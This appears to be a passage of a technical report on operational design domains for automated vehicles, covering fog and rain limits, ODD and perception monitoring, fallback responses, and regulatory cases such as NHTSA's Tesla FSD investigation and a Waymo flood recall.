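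The 2025 edition of BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain* is a guide to using ISO 34503 and no longer a separate taxonomy. Its scope includes detailed examples of how to describe wind and rainfall over space and time. BSI has also expanded the advice on grammar and removed the content that ISO 34503 replaced.

A limit can include a duration. ISO's draft gives the example of an ODD that allows up to two minutes of heavy rain, so that the car doesn't hand over control at every short burst. But a car at 100 km/h covers 3.3 kilometres in two minutes and is still inside its ODD throughout, so the developer must show that it can drive safely in heavy rain for at least that long.

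### Deriving a fog limit

PAS 1883 gives a unit for fog but no classes, so the developer has to work out a visibility limit. One approach is to find the lowest visibility at which the car can still stop within the distance its camera can see. The inputs below are illustrative and do not describe any real vehicle.

MOR is the distance over which the atmosphere reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. If each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the light, the share left after *d* metres is exp(−kd). Setting that share to 0.05 at a distance of one MOR gives k = ln(20)/MOR, or about 3/MOR. The contrast between an object and its background falls in the same way:

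C(d) = C₀ × exp(−3d/MOR)

Here C₀ is the contrast at close range. Suppose the obstacle is a van with a contrast of 0.8 and the detector needs a contrast of at least 0.1. The detector can then find the van up to this distance:

d = MOR × ln(0.8/0.1)/3 ≈ 0.69 × MOR

The distance the car needs to stop from speed *v* is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *t* is the delay before braking and *a* is the deceleration. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², which is half the hard braking on a dry road in the earlier examples, the results are:

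| Speed | Stopping distance | Minimum MOR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 31 m | 45 m |
| 80 km/h | 73 m | 105 m |
| 110 km/h | 132 m | 190 m |
| 130 km/h | 181 m | 261 m |

Increasing speed by 18%, from 110 to 130 km/h, increases the required visibility by 37%, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The problem is even greater for trains. According to *A Framework to Define Operational Design Domains for Automated Train Operations* (Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon, 2024), their braking distances are so long that on-board sensors are useful only where trains run on sight, such as on the approach to a station.

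The choice of obstacle affects the answer more than the other inputs do. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time for the car at 130 km/h.

| Change | Minimum MOR |
|---|---|
| None | 261 m |
| Delay of 1 second instead of 0.5 | 287 m |
| Braking of 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 340 m |
| Detector needs a contrast of 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 392 m |
| Obstacle has a contrast of 0.2 instead of 0.8 | 784 m |

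Detecting a grey car against a grey road requires three times the visibility that detecting the van does. So a developer who uses an easily visible test target to set the minimum visibility limit will set it much too low.

The model leaves out several effects, most of which make the true limit stricter. It assumes daylight and uniform fog, but real fog is patchy, and at night it scatters the car's own headlights back into the camera. Detection also depends on how large the object appears in the image, and a neural network has no single contrast threshold. Droplets on the lens blur the image at any MOR. The model also assumes a straight road and a stationary obstacle, so it does not cover oncoming vehicles.

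The car's measurement of visibility will also be imperfect. If it can be up to 20% too high, the car must leave the ODD when measured visibility falls to 313 metres, to ensure that true visibility is still at least 261 metres.

The formula applies to a camera. Khastgir notes that visibility relates directly only to sensors that use visible wavelengths. LiDAR light crosses the fog twice. If fog weakened laser light as much as visible light, one-eighth of the light would reach an object at 0.69 MOR, and one-sixty-fourth would remain after the round trip. Radar may detect the van well beyond the camera's range, which would justify a lower visibility limit for large metal objects. The developer would still need evidence for pedestrians and fallen cargo.

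### Limits that developers have declared

Developers' public statements tend to describe conditions in words, whereas the Capri trial used numbers. Waymo's company post *Creating an all-weather Driver* (27 October 2025) says that its robotaxis already handled rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that snow was the next step. Waymo divides snow into conditions in the air, from a light dusting to a whiteout, and conditions on the ground, such as covered roads, icy patches and roadside snowbanks. PAS 1883 uses the same division, which makes sense because the two call for different responses.

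Waymo's software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface. When the car detects less grip, it adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking. Heating elements and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear, and each car shares its weather data with the rest of the local fleet. Waymo tests the system on public roads, on closed courses where cars lose traction on ice, and in simulations, including one of a rare snowfall in New Orleans.

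Waymo had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow, in places such as Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra. Even 90,000 miles would be less than 0.1% of the more than 100 million fully autonomous miles behind its latest system, and they would be divided among many kinds of snow and ice. Waymo does not say how many of the snow miles its cars drove without a person at the wheel.

In its post, Waymo promises clear guidelines on when its cars will operate, based on local conditions, but gives no figure for snowfall, visibility or grip, so an outsider cannot tell from the post whether a given snowstorm would be inside the ODD. The company may well use precise limits internally, and has a practical reason not to publish them, since they would change with each software release.

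Level 3 cars started with narrower limits. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot, a system for motorway traffic, in Germany in 2022 with a top speed of 60 km/h, and raised this to 95 km/h in 2025. California approved the system in 2023 for use only in daylight and outside heavy rain and heavy fog, but the state's announcement gave no figures for either. BMW introduced Personal Pilot L3 in Germany in 2024, also at up to 60 km/h, and allowed its use in the dark.

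Such limits can differ partly because systems operate at different speeds. In the fog model, a car needs an MOR of 62 metres at 60 km/h and 145 metres at 95 km/h. A maker that raises the top speed of a Level 3 system therefore has to improve the sensors or raise the minimum visibility.

Aurora, which operates driverless lorries in Texas, began in spring 2025 with daytime runs in good weather between Dallas and Houston. It added night driving that summer and driving in rain later. Adding night driving first makes commercial sense for freight, because about half the hours in a year are dark. It also makes technical sense, because rain affects more of the sensors than darkness does.

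### Choosing between tight and loose limits

Tight limits reduce the range of weather that a developer has to test, but they also reduce the time the system is available. The amount of time lost varies greatly between conditions. Fog was so rare at Smith and colleagues' British site that even a limit far stricter than the one in the fog model would have ruled out little time there over the year. On some mornings, however, it would have made the system unavailable for the whole commute. A ban on driving in the dark rules out far more time, especially in winter.

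The choice between numbers and labels depends on the reader. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) argues that ISO 34503 is too detailed for comparing different systems, and proposes simple codes for regulators, researchers and the mass media. D means dry conditions only, R adds rain and wet roads, and I adds ice and snow. The codes are useful for distinguishing a robotaxi that stops in the rain from one that does not. But R covers both drizzle and a cloudburst, and the scheme leaves out wind and temperature, so it cannot serve as a safety limit.

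A measurable limit, such as 7.6 mm/h of rain, can also be hard to apply because the car may have no instrument that measures the rain rate. The rain rate also doesn't account for droplets on the lens, which affect detection too. Some developers may prefer a limit based on what the sensors can detect, such as a minimum detection range of 180 metres. This measures the danger more directly and works for any combination of rain, spray and dirt. However, a planner cannot look up the detection range in a weather forecast, and a blinded sensor may not detect its own loss of range. A developer can use both kinds of limit, with the weather limit used to decide whether a trip starts and the detection range used to control how the car drives.

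The third choice is between a fixed visibility limit and a speed that varies with visibility. In the fog model, a fixed limit based on 130 km/h takes the car out of its ODD when the MOR falls below 261 metres. A car that slows down could continue at about 110 km/h with an MOR of 190 metres, 78 km/h with 100 metres and 53 km/h with 50 metres. It would be available for longer and avoid many handovers.

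A variable speed has drawbacks. It relies on a continuous estimate of visibility, so errors in that estimate matter all the time, whereas with a fixed limit they matter only near the limit. The developer also has to test many combinations of speed and weather. On a motorway, a car that slows to 53 km/h in fog may be hit from behind by a driver who has not slowed down, so there has to be a lower limit on speed at which the car leaves the motorway. Other parts of the car's behaviour also have to change with the conditions. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, the minimum gap for a lane change grows in rain, fog and darkness. The paper also criticises ODDs more broadly for showing where a system may drive but not what it must be able to do there.

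### The risk at the boundary

One objection to a narrow ODD is that it moves risk to the boundary. The car drives itself less in bad weather, but it crosses the ODD's limits more often, and each crossing requires a handover or a manoeuvre that can go wrong. These crossings also happen as the weather is getting worse.

A simple calculation shows when the objection succeeds. Suppose a tighter rain limit removes 20 hours of automated driving a year from a Level 3 car and adds 40 ODD exits. Let *r* be the crash risk per hour of automated driving in that rain, *h* the risk per hour when the human drives in the same rain, and *q* the risk of a single exit. The tighter limit reduces the total risk only if

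20r > 20h + 40q, or q < (r − h)/2

The tighter limit cannot reduce the risk if the human is no safer than the system in that rain, however smooth the handovers are. If the human is safer, the limit reduces the risk only if each exit adds less risk than the human avoids by driving for half an hour in place of the system. A developer who counts only crashes under automated control would miss this, because that count excludes the 20 hours of human driving.

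The risk calculation is different for a robotaxi. If the operator cancels a trip because of rain, nobody drives that vehicle in the rain, and the operator can use forecasts to prevent many exits from the operational design domain. Passengers may travel by another car instead, so the risk does not necessarily disappear.

Developers can also reduce the risk at the boundary by setting the limit well inside what the system can handle. Suppose the car in the fog model can handle an MOR as low as 261 metres but its declared limit is 400 metres. If visibility falls steadily from 400 to 261 metres over half a kilometre of road, the car, at 130 km/h, has about 14 seconds when it is outside its ODD but can still see far enough to stop. If the fog bank has a sharp edge, the car has almost no time. This is why ISO's draft calls for tests across the boundary as well as on either side of it.

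## Detecting that a vehicle is leaving its weather or light limits

A weather limit protects a vehicle only if the vehicle or a remote supervisor notices when conditions no longer meet it. The ODD monitor does this by comparing current conditions with the declared limits, such as rain of up to 7.6 mm/h or visibility of at least 400 metres.

A vehicle can also have a monitor that checks whether its sensors and perception software are working well enough, whatever the cause of any problem. People easily confuse the two kinds of monitor because thick fog sets off both, but their results differ in other conditions. The table shows this for the car in the fog model, which needs a visibility (MOR) of 261 metres at 130 km/h and has a declared limit of 400 metres.

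| | Perception good enough | Perception degraded |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the limits** | Dry, clear afternoon | Dry, clear afternoon with mud on the camera |
| **Outside the limits** | MOR of 350 metres, in which the car can still stop for a van | MOR of 100 metres |

Rain, like mud, can make a camera unreliable while the car is still inside its ODD. At the British test site, droplets from rain of less than 7 mm/h blurred the camera, and a car with a rain limit of 7.6 mm/h would still be inside its ODD at that rate.

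Developers need both an ODD monitor and a perception monitor, because a car with only an ODD monitor would keep driving with a muddy lens. With only a perception monitor, it would drive onto black ice at full speed, since the ice doesn't affect the camera's view.

### Measuring the weather and light around the car

Most new cars already have a rain sensor to control the wipers. An infrared lamp shines into the windscreen at an angle. Dry glass reflects nearly all of the light back to a detector, but a drop on the outside lets some of it escape, so the signal falls. The sensor measures water on a few square centimetres of glass, and spray from a lorry has the same effect as rain. The reading also depends on speed. If raindrops fall at 6 m/s, a windscreen sloping at 30° to the horizontal catches about four times as much water at 110 km/h as when the car is parked, ignoring the airflow over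 the bonnet. To enforce a rainfall limit in mm/h, a developer has to correct for speed and calibrate the sensor against a rain gauge.

An ambient light sensor measures lux, which is enough to tell day from night. It can't detect glare, which depends on the direction of the light. The car can calculate the sun's position but not whether a cloud or a building is in the way. It can use the camera to check this. If the pixels around the calculated position stay at their maximum value, the sun is shining into the lens.

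An infrared sensor can help distinguish water from ice on the road by comparing reflections at wavelengths that the two absorb differently. A microphone in the wheel arch can pick up the sound of spray. Wheel slip is the most direct evidence of poor grip, but it becomes noticeable only when the car brakes, accelerates or steers hard enough to use much of the available grip. A car travelling at a steady speed on a straight, icy motorway may register almost no slip.

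LiDAR can measure fog through backscatter, the light that droplets reflect back to the sensor. After correction for the normal weakening with distance, backscatter from uniform fog falls as exp(−2kd), where *k* is the attenuation factor from the fog model and the 2 accounts for the trip out and back. If the corrected signal halves between 10 and 30 metres, then 2k × 20 = ln 2, so *k* is 0.0173 per metre and the MOR, about 3/k, is 173 metres. The calculation assumes that fog weakens infrared and visible light about equally, which is roughly true because the droplets are larger than either wavelength. The calculation works less well for rain, as Smith and colleagues' measurements in a light shower showed.

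A camera can make a separate estimate by measuring contrast. In the same fog, a lane marking 60 metres away would have half the contrast of one 20 metres away, because light from the marking crosses the extra 40 metres only once. The method needs markings that are equally worn and evenly lit, so it is unreliable at night and does not work on an unmarked road.

### Measuring what perception can still detect

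A car can record how far away it first detects each object. If it usually detects oncoming cars at 200 metres and the last few appeared at 90, its range has shrunk, whether from fog, spray or dirt. An empty road provides no such data, but a detailed map helps because it shows where signs and lamp posts should be. If the car does not detect a sign at 150 metres when it should, that is evidence of lost range.

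Disagreement between sensors is another warning sign. The Function Monitor in *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) compares the lists of objects that different perception models produce from different sensors. To avoid alarms about irrelevant objects, it compares only those in a "Safe Zone" around the car, which it calculates from speed, steering angle, braking distance and the car's dimensions. It raises an alarm if the models differ about an object's class, distance or size by more than a threshold from the developer's hazard analysis.

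The team tested it in a car park with a Volkswagen ID.3 that carried a camera and LiDAR. They placed a box bearing a poster of a car in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, while the LiDAR model detected a sparse group of points but did not classify it. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the monitor raised the flag and the car made an emergency stop. The design requires a majority of perception models to confirm each object, but the test used only two. When they disagreed there was no majority, so the monitor could detect a problem but not determine which sensor was correct.

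In the low-sun crash described at the start, a monitor like this could have helped, because LiDAR would probably have detected the van that the camera missed. Thick fog is harder to detect this way, because the camera and the LiDAR may both miss the van, in which case their lists match and the monitor raises no alarm. Radar would be the better sensor to compare against, since fog affects it least.

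Developers can also use the perception model's own uncertainty. A detector usually gives each object it reports a confidence score, and a fall in the average score may indicate bad weather. But it gives no score to objects it misses, and Patel and Jung's rain recordings suggest that scores for the objects it does report can also be misleading.

A related method detects images unlike the training data. The Anomaly Monitor of Aslam and colleagues uses neural networks, including autoencoders, which learn to reproduce images like those in their training data and reproduce other images poorly. In their second test, the monitor flagged a person lying in the road, and the car stopped. After the team retrained the perception model on the recording, the monitor no longer raised a flag. That is the intended result for a pedestrian, but the method needs care with weather. If a team added foggy images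 to the monitor's training data, it would stop flagging fog, whether or not the car could detect pedestrians in it.

Both tests were staged, neither involved bad weather, and the team reported no error rates. The team has also not yet validated the automatic switch to a simpler backup detector, which should happen when the monitor finds an anomaly. The work shows that such monitors can run on a real car and stop it, but not how often they would miss fog or report it falsely.

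### How early the warning comes

Suppose a Level 3 car at 110 km/h gives its driver ten seconds to take over. If it detects a fog bank only on reaching the edge and keeps its speed, it will travel 306 metres into the fog before the driver has control. With an MOR of 100 metres, the camera in the fog model can detect a van at 69 metres, but the car needs 132 metres to stop. Unless it slows down during the handover, it will spend about ten seconds unable to stop in time for a stationary van.

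The car has to request the handover at least 306 metres before the fog starts to finish it in time. The next table gives the warning time from several sources, using illustrative distances.

| Source of the warning | Distance from the edge | Time at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR backscatter from the nearest 30 metres | Less than 30 m | Less than 1 s |
| Camera that recognises the fog bank from outside | 150 m | 5 s |
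| Message from another car that has just entered the fog | 1 km | 33 s |
| Roadside visibility sensor | 5 km | 2 min 44 s |

Only roadside sensors and messages from other connected vehicles leave enough time, and both depend on equipment outside the car. Messages require another connected vehicle in the right place, and roadside sensors will miss a fog bank that lies between two of them.

Weather radar covers much larger areas, but ordinary rain radar barely registers fog droplets. Even for rain, a five-minute-old image with pixels one kilometre across is already rather old for a car that has travelled 9 kilometres since. The radar also measures rain some way above the ground. Forecasts can show hours in advance that fog is likely in a valley at dawn, but they cannot locate its edge to within 300 metres. Forecasts and radar are therefore most useful for deciding whether a trip should start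 and for giving the car advance notice of when trouble is likely.

The averaging period in an ODD limit also delays detection. With the limit of 7.6 mm/h averaged over one minute, a car that drives from dry weather straight into rain of 20 mm/h would travel for 23 seconds, or about 700 metres, before the average reached the limit, even with a perfect rain gauge. A ten-second average would reach it in about four seconds, but would also react to every short burst. The developer can keep the one-minute average for the ODD limit and rely on the perception monitor to react sooner.

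### Why most fog alarms can be false

Suppose there is fog during 0.5% of a car's driving time. A monitor's alarm is on for 95% of the foggy time (its sensitivity) and 1% of the clear time (its false-alarm rate). In 1,000 hours of driving, the alarm is on for 4.75 of the 5 foggy hours and 9.95 of the 995 clear hours. It is therefore correct for 4.75 of the 14.7 hours it is on, or 32%.

If each false alarm lasts ten seconds, the driver gets between three and four an hour. Few drivers would tolerate this, and those who did would soon learn to ignore the alarm. For 90% of its alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%, roughly a nineteenth of the original.

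Combining two monitors helps but involves a trade-off. The table assumes that both monitors have the same error rates as the original and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Foggy time detected | Clear time with an alarm | Alarm time that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 95% | 1% | 32% |
| Alarm if both detect fog | 90% | 0.01% | 98% |
| Alarm if either detects fog | 99.75% | 2% | 20% |

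Requiring both monitors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but almost doubles the amount of fog missed. It is also optimistic to assume that their errors are independent. Spray from a lorry can cause LiDAR backscatter and reduce camera contrast at the same time, so monitors that rely on these signals will often be wrong together.

Developers can instead require the alarm to persist for, say, five seconds. That removes many brief errors, but the car travels another 153 metres before it reacts. A camera that recognised the fog bank from 150 metres away would therefore no longer give any warning before the car reached it.

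A forecast can make alarms more reliable without delaying them. On a morning when fog is likely to fill 10% of driving time, fog is present for 91% of the time that the original monitor signals an alarm. The monitor itself is unchanged, but its alarms are correct more often because fog is more common. A developer could therefore set a sensitive threshold when fog is likely and a stricter one when it is unlikely, although the monitor would then take longer to detect unforecast fog.

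These figures are based on hours, but a developer also needs to count events. A monitor could reach 95% sensitivity by detecting all the fog in long episodes and missing every short patch, which would be dangerous on a road with many short patches. The missed 5% could also be the first few seconds of every fog bank, when the warning matters most.

### Monitors that learn the boundary

Engineers can also let an algorithm learn the signals and thresholds instead of choosing them by hand. Torfah and colleagues developed this idea in two 2022 papers, *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* and *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy*, both cited in *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components. Their approach treats the driving system as a black box and uses its behaviour to train a monitor. The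 monitor predicts from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave the conditions in which it is safe.

Suppose a team simulates 10,000 drives with varying rain, fog and sun, and labels each by whether the car stayed in its lane. The algorithm then searches for a rule that predicts the label. The simulator provides the exact fog density but a real car can't measure it, so the rule may use only what the car can measure or calculate, such as the rain sensor's reading, the sun's angle and the number of saturated pixels. "Monitorable" refers to this restriction. The algorithm might find that low sun on a wet road is dangerous even if nobody had listed that combination.

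A learned monitor like this partly merges the two questions, because it defines the domain as the conditions in which the system works. Its boundary may therefore differ from the limits the developer has declared. It also inherits the simulator's errors, such as a wet road that does not reflect the sun.

A developer can use a vision-language model instead of training a separate monitor for each condition. These models accept images and text together, so the developer can add a condition to the ODD by describing it in words. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), most of them at Volkswagen, tested four such models in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*. They collected ten images for each of 232 concepts based partly on ISO 34503 and asked the models to identify the main concept in each image. Twelve of the concepts were weather conditions.

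They measured recall, the share of images for which the model found the right concept.

| Model | Recall, all concepts | Recall, weather |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 |

With only 120 weather images, the gap between 0.77 and 0.72 is six images, too few to rank the top three reliably. Even the best missed about 28.

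GPT-4o's overall recall depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Recall was 0.40 when the researchers gave the model a plain list of the concepts, 0.59 when they split the task between five "experts", one of them for weather, and 0.73 when each expert also had to reason through the visible evidence. That last version used more than 24,000 text tokens per picture and submitted the picture five times, a heavy load for a monitor that has to react within a second. Asking the model to check its own answers reduced recall to 0.36.

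Ünal and colleagues conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a stand-alone monitor in a car. They recommend the models for offline work where a person can correct mistakes, such as checking a route against the ODD before a vehicle drives it. Newer models would probably have higher recall, but that alone would not show that they could serve as stand-alone monitors. A monitor's usefulness also depends heavily on its false alarms, as the false-alarm calculation shows, and the researchers could not count these because each image had only one label. Most of the images also showed daytime scenes, so the results provide little evidence of how the models perform in the dark.

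A second test, on a public collection of street images, did measure precision, which is the share of a model's detections that are correct. GPT-4o reached 0.82 and Gemini 0.71. But the test covered fixed objects such as signs and road markings, which are easier to recognise than whether rain is moderate or heavy. Ünal and colleagues point out that a false detection can cause an unnecessary fallback, which is itself a hazard in dense traffic.

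### Late and missing alerts in Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The best-documented failures of a perception monitor on public roads involve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver is responsible for watching the road and should respond to fog or glare without waiting for an alert. But the driver can learn what the cameras are missing only from an alert.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after four Tesla crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian. The agency initially described the problem broadly, as a failure of engineering controls to react to reduced visibility. By the time it closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. It had also narrowed the problem to FSD's "degradation detection system", the software that should detect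 when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

Tesla introduced that system when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone in mid-2021. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Even an attentive driver needs a second or two to react, and a car at 110 km/h travels 30 to 60 metres in that time. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

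The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. The estimate implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

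The count of nine may also be too low, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. Calculating a crash rate from it would require knowing how far FSD has driven in fog, dust and glare.

Most of Tesla's reply is not public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asks for permanent confidentiality for marked parts of its first response, arguing that disclosure would help competitors. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response has no public version. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that "direct photon counting" eliminates the camera's degradation in glare. Working from raw sensor data could recover detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it could not recover detail from saturated pixels, and it would not remove fog or dust from the air.

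Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended relying on cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which he accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but argued that no such radar existed and that ordinary radar made perception worse by adding noise. Electrek, which is strongly critical of FSD, replies that high-resolution radar is now common. Musk's argument is about detecting objects and does not address radar's value as a check on the cameras. Without another type of sensor for comparison, FSD has to judge from the camera images whether they are good enough.

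Tesla states in its owner's manuals that drivers must supervise the system. According to EnergyCapital HTX's *US safety agency pressures Texas-based Tesla over full self-driving claims, crash concerns*, NHTSA objected that the company's public statements suggested otherwise and asked it to "revisit its communications". Drivers who believe the car can drive itself are the most likely to depend on an alert.

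On the day it closed the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, which is the last stage before the agency either closes a case or seeks a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and six more recent incidents that may be related. It also covers the updated detection system, which the agency is concerned also fails to detect poor visibility or to warn drivers appropriately. The investigation was still open on 6 August 2026, when NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The 24 requests include ones for the timing of alerts and counts of false alarms.

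## Responding when conditions pass the limits

When a monitor reports that conditions have passed a limit, the driving system, its user or its operator has to respond. The responses below are ordered from mildest to most severe, and each creates its own risk.

| Response | When it helps | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Fog, spray or poor grip | Faster traffic hits the car from behind |
| Restrict manoeuvres | Slippery road, or a poor view to the side or rear | The car gets trapped behind an obstacle |
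| Reroute | The danger is in a known place, such as an underpass that floods | The detour is longer or just as bad |
| Request a handover | A driver is on board and has enough time | The driver takes over when visibility is worst |
| Stop in a safe place | The car cannot continue and nobody takes over | The car becomes an obstacle |
| Suspend the fleet | The same weather threatens many cars | Passengers lose their transport, and cars may not get back to the depot |

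Under the ISO and SAE definition, only the handover and the stop count as fallback, because the trip continues normally after the first three responses.

### Responses that keep the car moving

Slowing down should usually come first because it needs little warning. If a camera recognises a fog bank from 150 metres away, a car at 110 km/h has about five seconds before it enters the fog, half the time it needs for a ten-second handover. But by braking gently at 2 m/s², the car can slow to 78 km/h in 116 metres, before it reaches the fog. At that speed, the car in the fog model can stop within its detection range when visibility (MOR) is 100 metres, so it can safely complete the handover inside the fog.

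Slowing down works when the danger depends on speed, but it helps much less when a car is approaching deep water, which can carry away even a car that enters slowly.

Restricting manoeuvres means, for example, no overtaking and no turns across oncoming traffic. Suppose the car's rear sensors can detect other vehicles only up to 69 metres away in fog. If the car moved at 78 km/h into a lane where traffic was travelling at 130 km/h, a vehicle just beyond that range would reach it in about five seconds. However, a car that is not allowed to change lanes cannot reach the hard shoulder, so the developer has to exempt the manoeuvres that lead to a safe stop and test them in fog.

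Rerouting helps little in a widespread storm. During floods in Atlanta on 20 May 2026, a Waymo robotaxi carrying a newspaper videographer got stuck three times, and a 20-minute commute took two and a half hours, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026).

When the driver takes over in fog, the car's radar may still detect a van that the driver cannot see, so automatic emergency braking should stay on after the handover.

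### Stopping

Other vehicles can still run into a car that has stopped. Suppose that drivers in fog can see a stopped car from about 90 metres, take 1.5 seconds to react and brake at 6 m/s². They need 37 metres to stop from 50 km/h, 74 metres from 80 km/h and 124 metres from 110 km/h. Almost all drivers on a city street could stop in time, but the fastest drivers on a motorway could not.

The risk also grows with time. If ten vehicles a minute approach in the same lane and one in 100 is going too fast to stop, a dangerous approach will occur every ten minutes on average. A car that waits half an hour for help will face about three.

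Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, compare stopping places in similar terms. They consider a motorway lane the most dangerous place to stop and the hard shoulder usually the least. A lane on an urban or rural road is less dangerous than one on a motorway because the difference in speed is smaller. They stress that a minimal risk condition is the least risky state available at the time and may still be unsafe. They suggest narrowing the ODD to exclude situations where even that state would be unacceptable. A developer might, for instance, exclude a long bridge without a hard shoulder whenever fog is likely.

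### Leaving a minimal risk condition

A stopped car can stay where it is, return to traffic, or "limp" to a better place such as the next motorway exit. Kröger and Brettin found that existing rules give no detailed procedure for this step, although several specify who must approve a return to traffic.

| Rule | Who may authorise the car to leave |
|---|---|
| EU implementing regulation | The system's self-checks, an on-board or remote operator, or both, must confirm that the cause of the stop is gone |
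| German rules | A remote operator checks the manoeuvre that the system proposes and accepts it or selects another; if the vehicle requests an alternative, the operator must suggest one |
| Swiss rules | A remote operator checks and accepts the proposed manoeuvre; if the system cannot leave by itself, only a driver at the scene may move the car |
| ISO 23793-1 (2024) | A person must always be involved |

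The EU wording appears to let a car set off after its own checks, without anyone's approval, whereas ISO 23793-1 does not. To satisfy both, a developer therefore needs a person to give that approval.

After a car stops for bad weather, it is hard to establish that the weather has cleared. Suppose the car stops when visibility falls below 400 metres and may leave as soon as visibility rises above 400. In patchy fog, it could stop and start every few minutes. A stricter threshold for leaving, such as visibility above 600 metres for ten minutes, would prevent this but keep the car in a dangerous place for longer. After rain, the car also has to wait for its sensors to recover.

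Returning to traffic may be riskier than staying put, even after the weather has cleared. Kröger and Brettin give the example of a car on a motorway shoulder after rain, which would have to accelerate from a standstill into fast traffic, so the operator may decide to leave it there. Limping is also risky, because the remote connection may fail halfway or the moving car may confuse drivers who expect it to stay still.

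A remote operator is not an independent check on the car's perception either, because the operator relies mainly on data from the vehicle. Fog that blocks the cameras' view also blocks the operator's view when judging whether the car can leave.

In a fleet, many cars can need help at once. If a storm stops 100 robotaxis within a few minutes, and each needs three minutes from one of ten operators, the last car will wait about half an hour. Kröger and Brettin limit their analysis to private cars but note that a road shoulder may not have room for several stopped vehicles.

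The paper is more useful as a list of questions than as a measurement of risk. It lists nearly 30 reasons for stopping, including fog banks, sudden ice and flooding, but only five were worked through, in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight people. The examples it describes begin with technical failures, such as a loss of power, so nobody has yet tested the method on a car stopped by fog.

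### The Waymo flood recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood washed it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

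In its defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said that on faster roads the vehicle "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. The recall covered 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation Waymo driving systems, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

The car detected the water but did not respond adequately, although slowing down was a sensible first step. With the delay and braking from the fog model, a car needs 49 metres to stop from 40 mph but only about 15 metres from 20 mph. A car that slows to 20 mph can therefore keep examining the water until it is about 15 metres away. At that point it should stop unless it has good evidence that the water is shallow.

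Water depth is hard to judge from the surface, and small differences matter. If no water leaked in, a 2.2-tonne car with a footprint of 9 square metres would float once the water reached about 25 centimetres above its underside, and it would lose grip before that.

Stopping on a fast road is dangerous too, so a developer might not want the car to stop for every sheet of water. Let *p* be the probability that the water is too deep. The car should stop if

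*p* × harm from entering deep water > harm from stopping

If entering deep water is 50 times as harmful as stopping, the car should stop whenever *p*, the probability that the water is too deep, is above 2%. But if only one in 1,000 of the patches it flags is too deep, stopping for all of them would do more harm than good. A trade-off like this could explain why the defect affected only faster roads, but this is a guess because Waymo left the form's cause field blank.

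The form does not use SOTIF terms either, but the incident fits them. The classification here is this report's own, not a finding by Waymo or NHTSA. The flooded lane was the triggering condition, and driving on was the hazardous behaviour. If the software's rules only required the car to slow down, the cause was an insufficiency of specification. If the rules required a stop in deep water but the car could not estimate the depth, the cause was a performance insufficiency.

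Waymo restricted its service on the day of the incident, and its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The interim remedy narrowed what Waymo calls the approved scope of operation, which is roughly its ODD. Waymo used weather-related controls and changes to its cars' maps to exclude additional conditions with a high risk of encountering a flooded, higher-speed road. In ISO 21448 terms, it restricted the function but had not yet modified the system.

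Waymo told NHTSA that it was still developing the final remedy. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA marked the remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report. No amended report or final remedy had been found by early December 2026. Waymo may have improved the software without announcing the change as the remedy.

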